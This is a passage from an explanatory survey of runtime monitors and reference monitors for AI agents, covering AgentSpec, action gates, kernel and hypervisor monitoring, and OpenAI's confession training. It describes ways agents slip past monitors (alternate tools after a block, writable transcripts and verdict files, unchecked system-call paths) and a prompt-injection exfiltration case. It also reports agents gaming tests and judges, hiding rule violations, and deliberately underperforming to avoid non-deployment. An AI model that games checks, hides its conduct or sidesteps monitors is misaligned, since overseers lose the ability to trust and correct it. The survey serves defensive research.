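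Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has access only to the steps taken so far in one run, so it must judge that run without comparing it with others the program might have produced. It must reject a run that is unacceptable so far, even if later steps would correct the problem, because the program might stop before reaching them. If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

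Several properties people want from software don't meet the conditions. A monitor can't tell from a single run whether a program leaks a secret through its output, because that depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. A monitor also can't guarantee that a customer who has paid receives the service. It can prevent the seller's program from doing anything other than providing the service after the payment, but the program can still stop without providing it. For the same reason, halting an agent can't make it answer a request.

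A monitor that works by halting the program can't enforce every safety property. For example, it can detect when someone has waited more than thirty seconds, but it can't prevent this, because time keeps passing after the program halts. If the rule limits the number of program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it exceeds the limit, though the person will still be waiting.

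*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The program around an AI agent can block a tool call, but it can't stop time from passing or block a backup that another system starts at midnight. If the rule is that the agent must not be changing the database when the backup starts, a monitor has to block changes shortly before midnight, because at midnight it can only record the violation.

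A monitor that can edit a program's actions, by dropping, inserting or delaying them, can enforce more rules than one that can only halt the program. For example, an agent that buys supplies might be required to match every payment with an entry in the accounts. If a monitor that can only halt the agent allows a payment, the agent may stop before making the entry. If it forbids the payment, the agent can never buy anything. An editing monitor can hold the payment until the agent makes the entry, then release both. If the agent stops halfway, no money has moved. This works only if the agent can continue without the result of the held action. An agent that needs the receipt number to make the entry would wait forever.

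All these results assume that the monitor classifies events correctly. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways of sending a message, some of them obscure, and that the rule has to cover them all. The problem is severe for an agent that can run commands, because the agent can delete a file with the usual command, with a short Python script, or by writing an empty file over it. A monitor that looks only for the usual command can report "satisfied" after the file is gone.

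### A simple controller in reserve

A monitor can usually halt a program that reads files without causing harm, but halting the program that flies an aircraft is dangerous. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, gives the monitor another controller to switch to. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. The high-assurance controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to prove that it works, whereas the high-performance controller is too complex to verify.

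*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting method but can't verify a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the list through a verified component that prevents it from adding, removing or altering items. When the fast program finishes, this component reads the list once to check that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the program takes longer than promised, the slow method sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that this would hold even if a person did the fast sorting.

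Checking that a list is sorted is easier than sorting it. A flight controller's command is harder to check, because it may be impossible to tell whether it is the best command, or even a correct one. The monitor therefore checks only whether the aircraft would stay within the range of conditions that the simple controller could handle. It rejects any command that might take the aircraft outside that range and accepts the rest. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a new, sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller that uses the control laws of the older 747. The aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary controller can keep stable.

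The design is attractive for AI agents because it needs no proof about the complex part, but it does need proofs about everything else. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the switch or the simple controller, and the simple controller has to run on time and work despite the faults the engineers expect. According to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, the paper's main conclusion is that reliability depends on having a simple, dependable core, and that having several different versions of a component may help or harm. Many tasks of AI agents have no such core. For example, nobody has a small, verified program that writes adequate legal advice. The available fallback is often to leave things as they are and ask a person, which is safe when the agent is editing a file but less safe when a patient is waiting for a prescription.

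### Stopping distance

A monitor with a good fallback still has to switch to it early enough. Imagine a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) toward a stationary obstacle, with a simple fallback controller that brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If $v$ is the speed, $a$ the braking rate and $t$ the delay between the monitor's measurement and the start of braking, the car needs a distance of

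$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Braking alone takes $20^2 / (2 \times 5) = 40$ metres. With a delay of half a second, the car travels 10 metres before it starts to brake, so the monitor has to switch when the obstacle is 50 metres away. With a delay of two seconds, the car travels 40 metres before braking, so the monitor has to switch at 80 metres. If the slower monitor switched at 50 metres, the car would start to brake 10 metres from the obstacle and hit it at about 17 metres per second.

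The slower monitor can be equally safe if it switches at 80 metres, but it will take control more often, because it has to act before it is clear whether the main controller would brake safely at 60. Delay therefore makes a monitor either less safe or more likely to intervene needlessly.

Forecasting violations can recover some of the time. Ferrando describes predictive monitors, which estimate how likely a violation is before the trace contains one, and suggests that language models could supply the forecasts. A model trained on driving records might predict from a pedestrian near a crossing that the car will soon have to brake. If the forecasts proved unreliable, the monitor would ignore them and return to its ordinary verdicts. Ferrando proposes this as a research vision without testing it, and notes that a language model may respond too slowly for a car or a surgical robot.

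Unlike the car, most AI agents can be paused while a monitor checks their next action. When the agent asks to delete a file, the program around it holds the request until the monitor has decided. A two-second check therefore makes the task two seconds longer, but the file can't be deleted in the meantime. If the monitor instead reads the log afterwards, the agent keeps acting during the check, just as the car keeps moving. An agent that acts every three seconds will take about twenty more actions before a monitor running a minute behind raises the alarm.

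How much this delay matters depends on what those actions were. Someone can restore a file from a backup, but can't recall an email that a customer has read. A monitor has to check an action before it happens if nobody can undo it. Checking afterwards is enough when the damage is reversible or builds up slowly, as when an agent gradually overspends on computing.

Later checks also have better information. A monitor that reviews a script before it runs has to predict what the script will do, while one that runs afterwards can check which files changed. Designers can sometimes get this information before the original files change by running the script on a copy, inspecting the result, and then applying the changes to the originals. This is one way to hold an action back, as an editing monitor does, and it has the same limit, because an agent can't use a copy to test an action that affects a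 customer.

### The cost of watching

Checks take time and computing power. *Adaptive Monitoring* (Zavala, Franch and Marco, 2018), a review of 110 studies, describes monitoring as often resource-intensive and intrusive, so that designers have to balance its burden on the system against the accuracy, freshness and coverage of the data. In the web service, reading each server's load every second instead of every minute gives a faster warning but takes sixty times as many measurements.

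The overhead also depends on which events a rule concerns. Schneider notes that a rule about any part of a program's internal state may require a check at every machine instruction, because every instruction changes the state. A rule about opening files adds much less overhead, since opening a file requires a call to the operating system, which interrupts the program anyway. The monitor can also skip events that wouldn't change its own state. For example, under the rule against sending messages after reading a file, it can ignore every read after the first.

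An inline reference monitor can reduce the overhead further, because the tool that inserts the checks can analyse the program and remove those that are irrelevant at each place. Schneider and a colleague built prototypes of this for two kinds of compiled code. The inserted monitor enforces the same rules as a separate one, provided the program can't bypass or alter it and the tool that inserted it is trustworthy.

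Checking an AI agent's actions against simple rules takes very little time compared with running the language model. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, measured a layer that checks an agent's actions against written rules. Evaluating a rule's conditions took an average of 2.8 milliseconds for a programming agent whose runs lasted about 25 seconds, so a hundred evaluations would lengthen a run by about 1 per cent. For an agent controlling a robotic arm, evaluation took 1.1 milliseconds in runs of about 10 seconds. Delays become noticeable when the system responds to a broken rule by consulting a person or calling another language model.

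### Written rules for AI agents

A rule in AgentSpec names an event, the conditions to check when it occurs, and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, one rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, makes the agent ask the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run an action prepared in advance, or have the agent's own model reconsider. In the last case, the rule detects the problem from outside but leaves the decision to the agent.

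Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files or installing untrusted software, and wrote an AgentSpec rule for each category. They report that AgentSpec prevented unsafe execution in over 90 per cent of cases. By their own counts, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79 per cent. The figure rises to 91 per cent without two categories in which the agent had ignored the instruction and written harmless code. In the other 23 categories, the rules didn't flag 31 programs, and 22 of these were in a single category, code that can leak secrets through indirect signs such as timing. The researchers examined the 333 flagged programs, judged 58 to be harmless and let them run. The test used only risky instructions, so it doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

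The robotic-arm test did include safe tasks. Without the rules, the agent carried out hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, up to 79 per cent of the time, depending on the category. With the rules it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. One rule, which accounted for 96 of the 250 hazardous cases, stops the agent from pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of objects allowed to get wet. Because the list names what is allowed, the rule protects appliances nobody thought of, but it also stops the agent from watering a houseplant that isn't listed.

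Writing such rules takes work, so Wang and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write some. For the programming agent, the model's rules caught 87 per cent of the risky code in cases it had not seen. Some of the misses came from rules that covered only the files named in the examples. In the robot test, the model simply banned pouring. For a self-driving car, the hand-written rules prevented illegal driving in all eight scenarios, and the model's rules did so in five. One of the model's rules made the car stop suddenly when an obstacle came within five metres. At the braking rate used above, a car can stop in that distance only if it is travelling at about 7 metres per second (25 kilometres per hour) or less. At higher speeds, the rule would correctly detect a stationary obstacle, but too late for the car to stop before reaching it.

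AgentSpec's tests concern actions that are dangerous in themselves, but other errors look like normal work. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied a simulated airline's customer-service agent, which was told, for example, not to cancel certain tickets. The booking software doesn't enforce those instructions. It cancels any reservation that exists and reports success, and the agent then tells the customer that all is well. In 78 per cent of the failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

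They added four gates, small programs that read the proposed action and the current booking before the action runs. A gate makes no use of a language model. It either lets the action through or rejects it with a reason, after which the agent can try something else. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the success rate over 250 runs rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repetition with 750 runs gave nearly the same gain. Most of it came from the tasks in which a gate rejected something. These were 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on them rose by 19.2 points, which contributes

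$$\frac{26}{50} \times 19.2 \approx 10.0$$

points to the overall gain of 12.4. The other 2.4 points came from tasks in which no gate acted, and may be chance.

The gates performed very differently. The one that checked whether a ticket was eligible for cancellation was right in all 161 of its rejections and produced almost all of the benefit. Another was right in only 5 per cent of its rejections. Both applied explicit rules to the same database, so a check written as ordinary code is predictable but not necessarily correct.

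The gates rejected something the stronger agent, GPT-5.2, attempted in 43 of 250 runs, compared with 83 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent with the gates in place, but Reddy and colleagues call this result only suggestive because they didn't repeat it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested gates on the same benchmark and found no significant effect. A gate can't raise the success rate of an agent that seldom attempts what the gate forbids, or of one that can't find another way to finish after a rejection. A gain in one set-up is therefore poor evidence that gates will help in another.

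Gates also added little in a simulated shop, where the tools already blocked forbidden actions. The airline could get much the same protection by building the checks into its booking software. Either way, the check runs outside the agent and before the booking changes, and it doesn't depend on the language model's assessment of the cancellation. If a gate crashes, the action goes ahead. That is acceptable in an experiment on success rates, but it would need to change in a system that controls irreversible actions.

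### A monitor that reads the execution record

Reddy and colleagues knew the rules they wanted to enforce, but often nobody has written down what a correct action would be, so a monitor has to look for general signs of trouble. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested a monitor that reads the record of an agent's tool calls. It withholds the agent's answer after a second failed call, or if the answer contains a number that appears in none of the tool results. It calls no language model and typically takes 7 microseconds per run.

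The results at first look good. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8 to 32.8 per cent, while the monitor withheld answers on 33.5 per cent of tasks. But withholding answers reduces the number of wrong ones even if a coin toss decides which to withhold. Random withholding at the same rate would have left

$$55.8 \times (1 - 0.335) \approx 37.1$$

per cent wrong. Only about 4 of the 23 points of improvement came from choosing the right answers to withhold. The rule about failed calls chose fairly well, but the rule about numbers chose worse than chance, partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures.

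Even those 4 points are doubtful. The scoring compared answers with reference texts that mostly described the task and didn't contain the correct result, so an answer could score as right by mentioning the right city. Gurram then rescored the tasks by recomputing what the tools should have returned. In the comparison run without the monitor, 70 per cent of all answers were wrong, but on the tasks where the monitor had withheld an answer, only 54 per cent were wrong. The monitor withheld 186 answers and caught 100 wrong ones, while withholding the same number at random would have caught about 130. Some of this difference may be noise, because two identical runs of the same model often disagree, but the comparison doesn't support the claim that the monitor picked out wrong answers. Gurram first posted the study in April 2026 and has since withdrawn a claim that the monitor reduced false answers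 on every model that called tools.

The monitor also missed an important kind of error, in which a call runs normally but requests the wrong thing. Gurram changed one detail of an agent's first tool call, for instance by asking for the weather in Manchester when the user had asked about London. The call returned a genuine forecast for the wrong city. The rule about failed calls flagged 3.2 per cent of these runs and 3.5 per cent of the same tasks without the change. The agents were little better at noticing the change. Where the altered calls ran without errors, the share of wrong results rose from 26.3 to 71.0 per cent.

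A monitor can't tell from the record of a successful call alone that it was the wrong call. It also needs the user's request, so that it can compare the city in the call with the city in the request. Gurram tried such a check on recorded runs, and it separated altered calls from normal ones, but partly because of how the experiment had created the alterations. A monitor might also look for signs of a wrong call in the agent's written reasoning or internal values, but the record of tool calls contains neither.

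### When harm is rare

In the airline test, a gate rejected something in a third of GPT-4o-mini's runs. An agent in everyday use may cause serious harm far less often, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful. The monitor detects 95 per cent of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day it produces

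$$9{,}999 \times 0.01 \approx 100$$

false alarms and 0.95 real ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Better detection would hardly help, since even a monitor that caught every harmful action would raise the same hundred false alarms. The false-alarm rate has to fall:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
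| 0.01% | 1 | 49% |

If a person spends two minutes checking each alarm, the monitor with the 1 per cent rate creates more than three hours of work a day, nearly all of it on harmless actions. Someone who has dismissed ninety false alarms may well dismiss the real one, much as Claude Code's users stopped reading the requests they approved. If the monitor blocks actions without asking anyone, the company avoids this work but loses about a hundred legitimate actions a day.

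An exact rule can do much better, as the cancellation gate did, but only for harm that someone has defined. For other harms, a company can use a fast monitor to select suspicious actions and a slower, more thorough one to examine them. If the second monitor has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it reduces the hundred daily false alarms to about one, and together the two still catch about 90 per cent of harmful actions. If it tends to misjudge the same actions as the first, most of the false alarms will remain.

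## Protecting the monitor from the system it watches

An accurate monitor is no use if the base system can switch it off. Rainbow's builders had little reason to worry about this, because a slow web service doesn't normally interfere with the layer that manages it. They wanted separation to make repair rules easy to change. Security engineers want separation because a fault in the base system, or an intruder who controls it, could also damage the monitor.

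If the company moves the web service's rule about slow pages into a separate module that runs in the same process as the service, an engineer can edit the rule in one place, but the module isn't protected from the service. A memory error in the code that builds pages could overwrite the module's time limit, and an intruder who took over the service could change it deliberately. Running the module in its own process would protect the limit from the memory error, but not from an intruder with the same user account as the module.

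A system that withstands accidents may still not withstand attacks, because an attacker looks for weak points that a bug would hit only by chance. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers and write their own programs on them. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the Air Force, Anderson (1972) reported that operating systems gave limited protection against accidental violations and almost none against deliberate ones, even though they already had to survive users' buggy programs.

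### The reference monitor

Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor. Whenever a running program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the reference monitor checks whether the program's user has permission for that kind of use, such as reading a file but not changing it. Anderson took the idea from earlier work by Lampson, Graham and Denning, and set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it:

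1. It must be tamper-proof. If anyone can alter it, nobody can rely on its decisions.
2. It must always be invoked, even for the operating system's own actions. Most operating systems of the time could use any part of the computer's memory unchecked.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it, exhaustively if necessary, and so establish that it is correct.

The third requirement explains why Anderson didn't ask for better operating systems instead. Operating systems at the time had 100,000 instructions or more, too many for anyone to check, and so much of this code ran with full privileges that a mistake almost anywhere could undo the protection. A small reference monitor reduces the amount of code that has to be right.

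Anderson describes a reference monitor as a device for containing programs. It is not a complete security system, because other parts of the system have to record who may do what. If a company permits an agent to issue refunds of any size, even a flawless reference monitor will allow a refund of a million pounds.

The table below applies the requirements to three designs. The third uses a hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath the operating system that lets one physical computer run several virtual ones.

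| Design | Tamper-proof? | Always invoked? | Small enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check inside the program | No, because the program shares its memory and permissions | Only where a programmer put a check | The check may be short, but a proof would have to cover all the code that could alter or skip it |
| Separate process on the same machine | Only if it has its own account and the operating system is sound | Only for events that the program or the operating system passes to it | The process may be small, but its protection depends on the whole operating system |
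| Monitor beneath the operating system | Yes, unless the hypervisor has a flaw | For the hardware operations it intercepts, but it can't directly recognise an event such as a refund | The hypervisor may be, but the monitor also needs code to interpret what it reads |

### Monitoring from beneath the operating system

*A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) proposed the third design, which runs the operating system in a virtual machine and puts the monitor outside it. The design was meant to avoid the weaknesses of two alternatives. A monitor on the computer it watches can examine processes and files, but an intruder who takes over the computer can disable it. A monitor on the network is harder for the intruder to reach, but it can examine only network traffic.

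The hypervisor isolates the monitor, so even an intruder with complete control of the virtual machine's operating system can't alter it. The monitor can inspect all of the virtual machine's memory, processor registers and devices. The hypervisor can also stop the virtual machine at chosen operations, such as a write to protected memory, and wait for the monitor's decision. If the monitor crashes before deciding, the virtual machine stays suspended. When a monitor that runs on the computer it watches crashes, the computer usually keeps running unwatched. The airline agent's actions likewise went ahead when a gate crashed.

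The monitor receives raw memory, which is hard to interpret. Suppose it has to check whether anyone has altered the program that handles remote logins. The hypervisor can supply any page of memory, but the page doesn't identify the program it belongs to. The monitor has to work out where the operating system has put the program's code and which parts are currently on disk. Garfinkel and Rosenblum therefore added a library that uses knowledge of the operating system's internal structures to find such information. Each operating system needs a matching library, and the library may return wrong results if an intruder changes those structures. The monitor can then fall back on cruder checks, such as searching all of memory for fragments of known malicious programs.

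The Livewire prototype had six checking modules. One compared the list of processes reported by the operating system's own tools with the list in the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. A process missing from the tools' list suggested that someone had hidden it. Another module made important parts of the kernel read-only and blocked every kernel backdoor in the tests. These backdoors were publicly available attack tools, so the tests don't show how Livewire would handle an attack designed specifically against it.

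Checks that waited for a forbidden operation caused no measurable slowdown while nothing triggered them. Modules that examined memory at regular intervals slowed the computer, and the slowdown became erratic when the intervals were short. Garfinkel and Rosenblum avoided intercepting very frequent events, such as every request to the kernel, because each interception takes time.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum argue that a hypervisor is simple enough to get right, and they cite two research hypervisors of about 30,000 lines each. However, Livewire ran on a modified version of VMware Workstation, a commercial product whose source code outsiders could not review. Livewire's library came from an existing tool for analysing system crashes, and they wanted to replace it with something much smaller, ideally in a safer language. So the design could plausibly meet Anderson's third requirement, but the prototype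 did not.

### Protecting checks inside the program

In an inline reference monitor, a tool inserts the checks into the program. These checks can be much better protected than ordinary ones, even though the monitor resembles the entry in the first row of the table.

In *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies*, Erlingsson and Schneider (1999) give two reasons for building the monitor into the program. If the monitor has its own memory, the computer must switch from the program to the monitor and back for every check, which takes time. An outside monitor also gets control only at events that the hardware or operating system passes on, such as opening a file. When a web browser lets a helper application use one of the browser's features, there may be no such event, so an outside monitor can't check that use.

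The page-timing aspect described earlier also ran inside the web service, but other code in the service could reset the aspect's running total. Erlingsson and Schneider's tool SASI has to prevent the program from changing the monitor's variables, jumping past its checks, or altering the code. It can do this by verifying the program before it runs or by inserting extra checks.

The Java version relies mainly on verification. Compiled Java code carries type information, which a verifier can use to confirm that the program follows the language's rules. Those rules prevent the program from accessing the monitor's variables, given the names and types SASI assigns them. The program also can't jump to an instruction without a label, and SASI puts no labels inside its checks, so the program can't enter a check halfway through. SASI must also forbid the program to load new code or use reflection while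 it runs, because the facilities that made Maes's self-inspecting programs powerful would also let a program interfere with its monitor.

Code for Intel processors lacks this type information, so SASI inserts checks that limit where the program may write and jump. Erlingsson and Schneider argue by contradiction that these checks are enough. Suppose some instruction is the first to defeat the monitor. It must be a write or some kind of jump, and SASI has put a check immediately before every such instruction. Since nothing has defeated the monitor yet, that check is intact and halts the program before the instruction runs, which contradicts the supposition. The argument assumes that the gcc compiler produced the program and followed its usual conventions, so anyone who relies on the monitor must also trust the compiler.

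A monitor can be tamper-proof and always invoked without running in its own process. The tools that users of the Intel version have to trust came to about 5,000 lines of code, not counting the compiler.

The slowdown varied widely. Three Intel test programs took 1.36, 1.65 and 3.64 times as long with the memory checks as without them, and the program that used memory most heavily slowed down most. With a specialised tool that enforced the same memory rule, they took 1.33, 1.58 and 2.38 times as long. In Java, Erlingsson and Schneider used SASI to reproduce the language's standard security checks and found no statistical difference in performance from the built-in version. *IRM enforcement of Java stack inspection* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 2000) later examined another Java security mechanism and again found that one of the inline versions was competitive with the built-in one.

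Even so, they did not think either SASI prototype could become a practical tool, partly because their language for writing rules was awkward. Intel machine code doesn't even mark where one function calls another, so rule writers had to reconstruct such events from patterns of instructions. Vanoverberghe and Piessens later pointed out, in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language*, that it is hard to ensure every relevant event reaches the monitor in modern object-oriented code. Sridhar and Hamlen, in *Flexible In-lined Reference Monitor Certification*, warn that the amount of trusted code can grow quickly when engineers use aspects to insert the checks. They want a separate verifier to certify the finished program, so that nobody has to trust everything that produced it.

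Some designs run the monitor inside the virtual machine and use the hypervisor to prevent the virtual machine from altering the monitor's code. The monitor can then get a list of processes directly from the operating system instead of reconstructing it from raw memory. Livewire had already protected the kernel's code in this way. *Building Trustworthy Intrusion Detection through VM Introspection* (Baiardi and Sgandurra, 2007) presents a tool that combines ordinary intrusion detection with a separate virtual machine for introspection. A monitor's code is easier to protect than its working data, because the code shouldn't change while the data has to. Even with this protection, an intruder who controls the operating system may give the monitor false information.

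### Logs and permissions for AI agents

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies Anderson's requirements to AI agents. Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged mode, and the title refers to how an agent's commands normally run with the full authority of the person who started it. A rule in the agent's prompt, such as an instruction to stay in one folder, fails all three requirements. The model may not follow the rule, text from a web page may override it because both are part of the same input, and nobody can prove how the model will respond. Nothing like Java's verifier exists for a language model, so an inline reference monitor can protect the program around the model but can't make the model follow a rule in its prompt.

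Li and colleagues rate mechanisms outside the model much higher. They judge that AgentSpec and sandboxes, which limit the files and network addresses a program can reach, both meet all three requirements. But when they tested three programming agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI), they found that the agent could still reach some monitoring data outside the model. They tested one version of each product, all with the same underlying model, and did not measure how often attacks would succeed.

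Each of the three products keeps a transcript of the session in files that the agent's own tools may be able to modify, and none verifies where the saved records came from when a user resumes a session. The transcript is useful for finding ordinary bugs, but it is weak evidence about whether the agent misbehaved. VIGIL had the same weakness because it relied on a log that the reminder agent wrote.

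Li and colleagues call for a log outside the agent that records every tool call, allows new entries but no changes to old ones, and links each action to the input that caused it. An investigator could then find out which document led an agent to delete a file. The program that carries out tool calls could send each record to a service under a different account before the call runs. The agent's account would need no access to the log. The time should also come from outside the agent. In all 15 runs of one test, the agents accepted the time a tool gave them without checking it against another source, so a rule such as "no deployments before Monday" needs a clock that the agent's tools can't affect.

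Permissions matter for the same reason. An agent often starts sub-agents to handle parts of a task. In all 45 runs of another test, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could. If the agent's program starts the monitor in the same way, the monitor may run under the user's account too. One product's reviewer, also a language model, stored its verdicts in a file that the agent could write to. A protected monitor needs its own account, with its rules, settings and verdicts stored where the agent cannot write.

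A company can also withhold credentials from the agent. In the experiments, Li and colleagues kept the key for the language model service in a relay outside the agent's container, so the agent could use the service without having the key. A monitor could similarly hold the password for a payment system and use it only for payments it had approved. If the agent had no other way to pay, every payment would have to go through the monitor, and payments would stop if the monitor crashed.

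### Does every action pass through the monitor?

Without such an arrangement, it is hard to be sure that a monitor is always invoked. In the three programming agents, many checks belonged to individual tools, so a limit on one tool didn't necessarily apply to another that could have the same effect. In one test, an agent wrote a file outside its permitted folder in all five runs, four times after its file tool had blocked the write. Nobody had attacked the agent; the model used another tool to finish its task.

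The remedy is to put the check where the effects of all the tools have to pass. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes three ways to do this, from weakest to strongest. Programmers can agree to route all tool calls through one place in the code. They can add a program that searches the code for calls that bypass it, though it will not find all of them. Or they can use the kernel or the network settings to let the tools' processes reach only the monitor, which takes more work to set up but doesn't depend on programmers keeping to the agreement.

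*AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts an agent's system calls and checks them before the kernel carries them out. Programs need the kernel to open files or start other programs, and system calls are how they ask it to. If a script makes ten calls and one is forbidden, AgentBouncer can block that one and let the others proceed, whereas a check on the whole script would have to allow or refuse all ten.

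Even a monitor in the kernel can miss some of an agent's actions. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' tool calls in the kernel, and it first claimed that the system covered every path from the agent to the rest of the computer. That claim was withdrawn after a later test listed 59 paths and found that only 43 went through a check. The system covered the tool interface completely but still left some direct system calls unchecked. A claim that a monitor is always invoked is therefore credible only if someone has listed the paths and tested them.

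When the aim is only to observe, the kernel can also provide a more complete record than the agent's own program. *Agent-Warden* (2026) notes that an application's trace may omit what happens inside scripts the agent generates or other programs it starts. The kernel's record includes the processes and files involved. As with virtual machine introspection, however, it may show that a process opened a file and contacted an address without showing whether this was part of the user's task.

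*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records both an agent's exchanges with its language model and its actions in the kernel. To link the two, it traces each process back to the agent that started it, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response, and matches names or commands in the response with those in the action. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second language model concluded from those 37 that the agent's actions didn't fit its task.

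Recording the events with AgentSight lengthened three programming tasks by 0.4, 3.4 and 4.9 per cent, but Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with it and three times without. The second model's analysis runs separately without delaying the agent, so AgentSight can report an attack but does not block it. Zheng and colleagues describe the kernel as a tamper-proof boundary, which is true only if the agent lacks administrator rights and the kernel has no serious flaw. A hypervisor would protect the monitor even if the agent gained control of the kernel.

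### A language model as the reference monitor

A language-model monitor can't meet Anderson's third requirement, because nobody can analyse it as they could Rainbow's rules. Li and colleagues add that the monitor has to read text that the agent controls, including the action being judged, so it is not fully independent even if it runs on another machine. Other designs assume they meet the requirement. *Kairos* (2026), which can hold back an agent's actions until they pass a check, explicitly assumes that its monitor is tamper-proof and small.

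Engineers can, however, verify the program around the model. This program intercepts an action, sends it to the model for a verdict, and releases it only if the model returns a valid approval. The program can guarantee that no action runs without an approval, but not that the approval is right. Li and colleagues tested this part in Claude Code and Codex CLI by simulating five kinds of failure, such as an empty reply or a lost connection. Both products blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries. When the model was working normally, it approved 30 of 30 harmless actions in Codex CLI and 14 of 15 in Claude Code. Li and colleagues did not test whether it would also approve harmful ones.

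Fixed rules can limit the damage from a wrong approval. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes Progent, which checks the tool name and inputs of every call against written policies and always gives the same answer for the same call. If a language model can only refuse actions that such rules already permit, its mistakes may block useful work but can't allow anything the rules forbid. AgentBouncer gives its language model more power by letting it decide any request that its fixed profile doesn't cover, based on whether the request is safe and necessary for the task. This way nobody has to foresee every request, but for those the profile doesn't cover, the protection is only as good as the model's judgement.

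## Can an AI agent judge its own conduct?

AgentBouncer uses a language model to decide on requests that its fixed rules don't cover, and a developer could give that job to the same model that made the request. Suppose a company tells a programming agent to fix a bug in its billing software, and the agent gets the tests to pass by editing a test instead of fixing the bug. Before the change goes live, the program running the agent can ask it, in the same conversation, to rate the risk of the change from 0 to 10, and hold the change if the rating is high.

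Self-review of this kind takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the whole session and the surrounding program can keep the results. A separate reviewer has to read the session from the beginning. The agent also has all the context, including the user's request, the files it opened and the error messages it got. A reviewer that receives only the edited test might conclude that the test was out of date.

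The agent may even have information that never appears in the session. A model reviewing its own work can use the internal values it computed while doing that work, as Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog. If those values represented the edited test as a trick and the model never wrote this down, self-review could in principle reveal it, but the transcript would not. Barak and colleagues have not measured how much this helps.

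### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has trained models to report their own misconduct. After the model answers a user, it gets a request for a "confession", in which it lists what a good answer should have done, states whether its answer did each of those things, and notes any uncertainties. Another language model judges the confession and rewards it only for honesty. The confession does not affect the reward for the original answer. Barak and colleagues compare this to a tip line where an offender can collect the reward for turning himself in and still keep the proceeds of the crime.

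Barak and colleagues argue that a model that learns to fool the judge of its answers need not learn to fool the judge of its confessions, because honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward for the confession. If a genuine solution to a hard programming problem has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50 per cent chance, training will favour the trick. Denying the trick in the confession might also work half the time, but the model can instead show exactly how the trick works, which is easy to write and easy to check. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, training will favour honesty in the confession.

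They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a chef's letter in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put the required number after each sentence whatever its real length. In the published example, an eleven-word sentence ends in "(12)". As training continued, the judge got worse at detecting broken rules in the answers. The same weak judge graded the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. This supports the argument about incentives, at least for faults that a judge can easily confirm once someone has pointed them out.

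The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reports that, in stress tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke a rule and then hid it at a rate of 4.4 per cent. How good that is depends on how often the model broke a rule. For example, if the figure is a share of all answers and the model broke a rule in a fifth of them, it hid 22 per cent of its violations.

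Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after training, using a newer version of the method. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failure and less likely to say it was unsure. One test showed the opposite result. The model had a reason to do badly on purpose, because a high score would stop its deployment, and it often admitted giving wrong answers but not why. Barak and colleagues regard most of these as borderline cases, but a monitor would most need the reason here, since it separates sabotage from a mistake.

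Confessions failed more often when the model was confused than when it had deliberately broken a rule. If the billing agent believed that the user wanted the test changed, it could honestly report that it had followed instructions. The fixed format also limits a confession to the questions someone thought to ask. In many of OpenAI's tests, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the model's chain of thought, although some of those tests measured how hints influenced the model, which has little to do with wrongdoing. A confession also comes after the act, so it can't stop the agent from sending an email.

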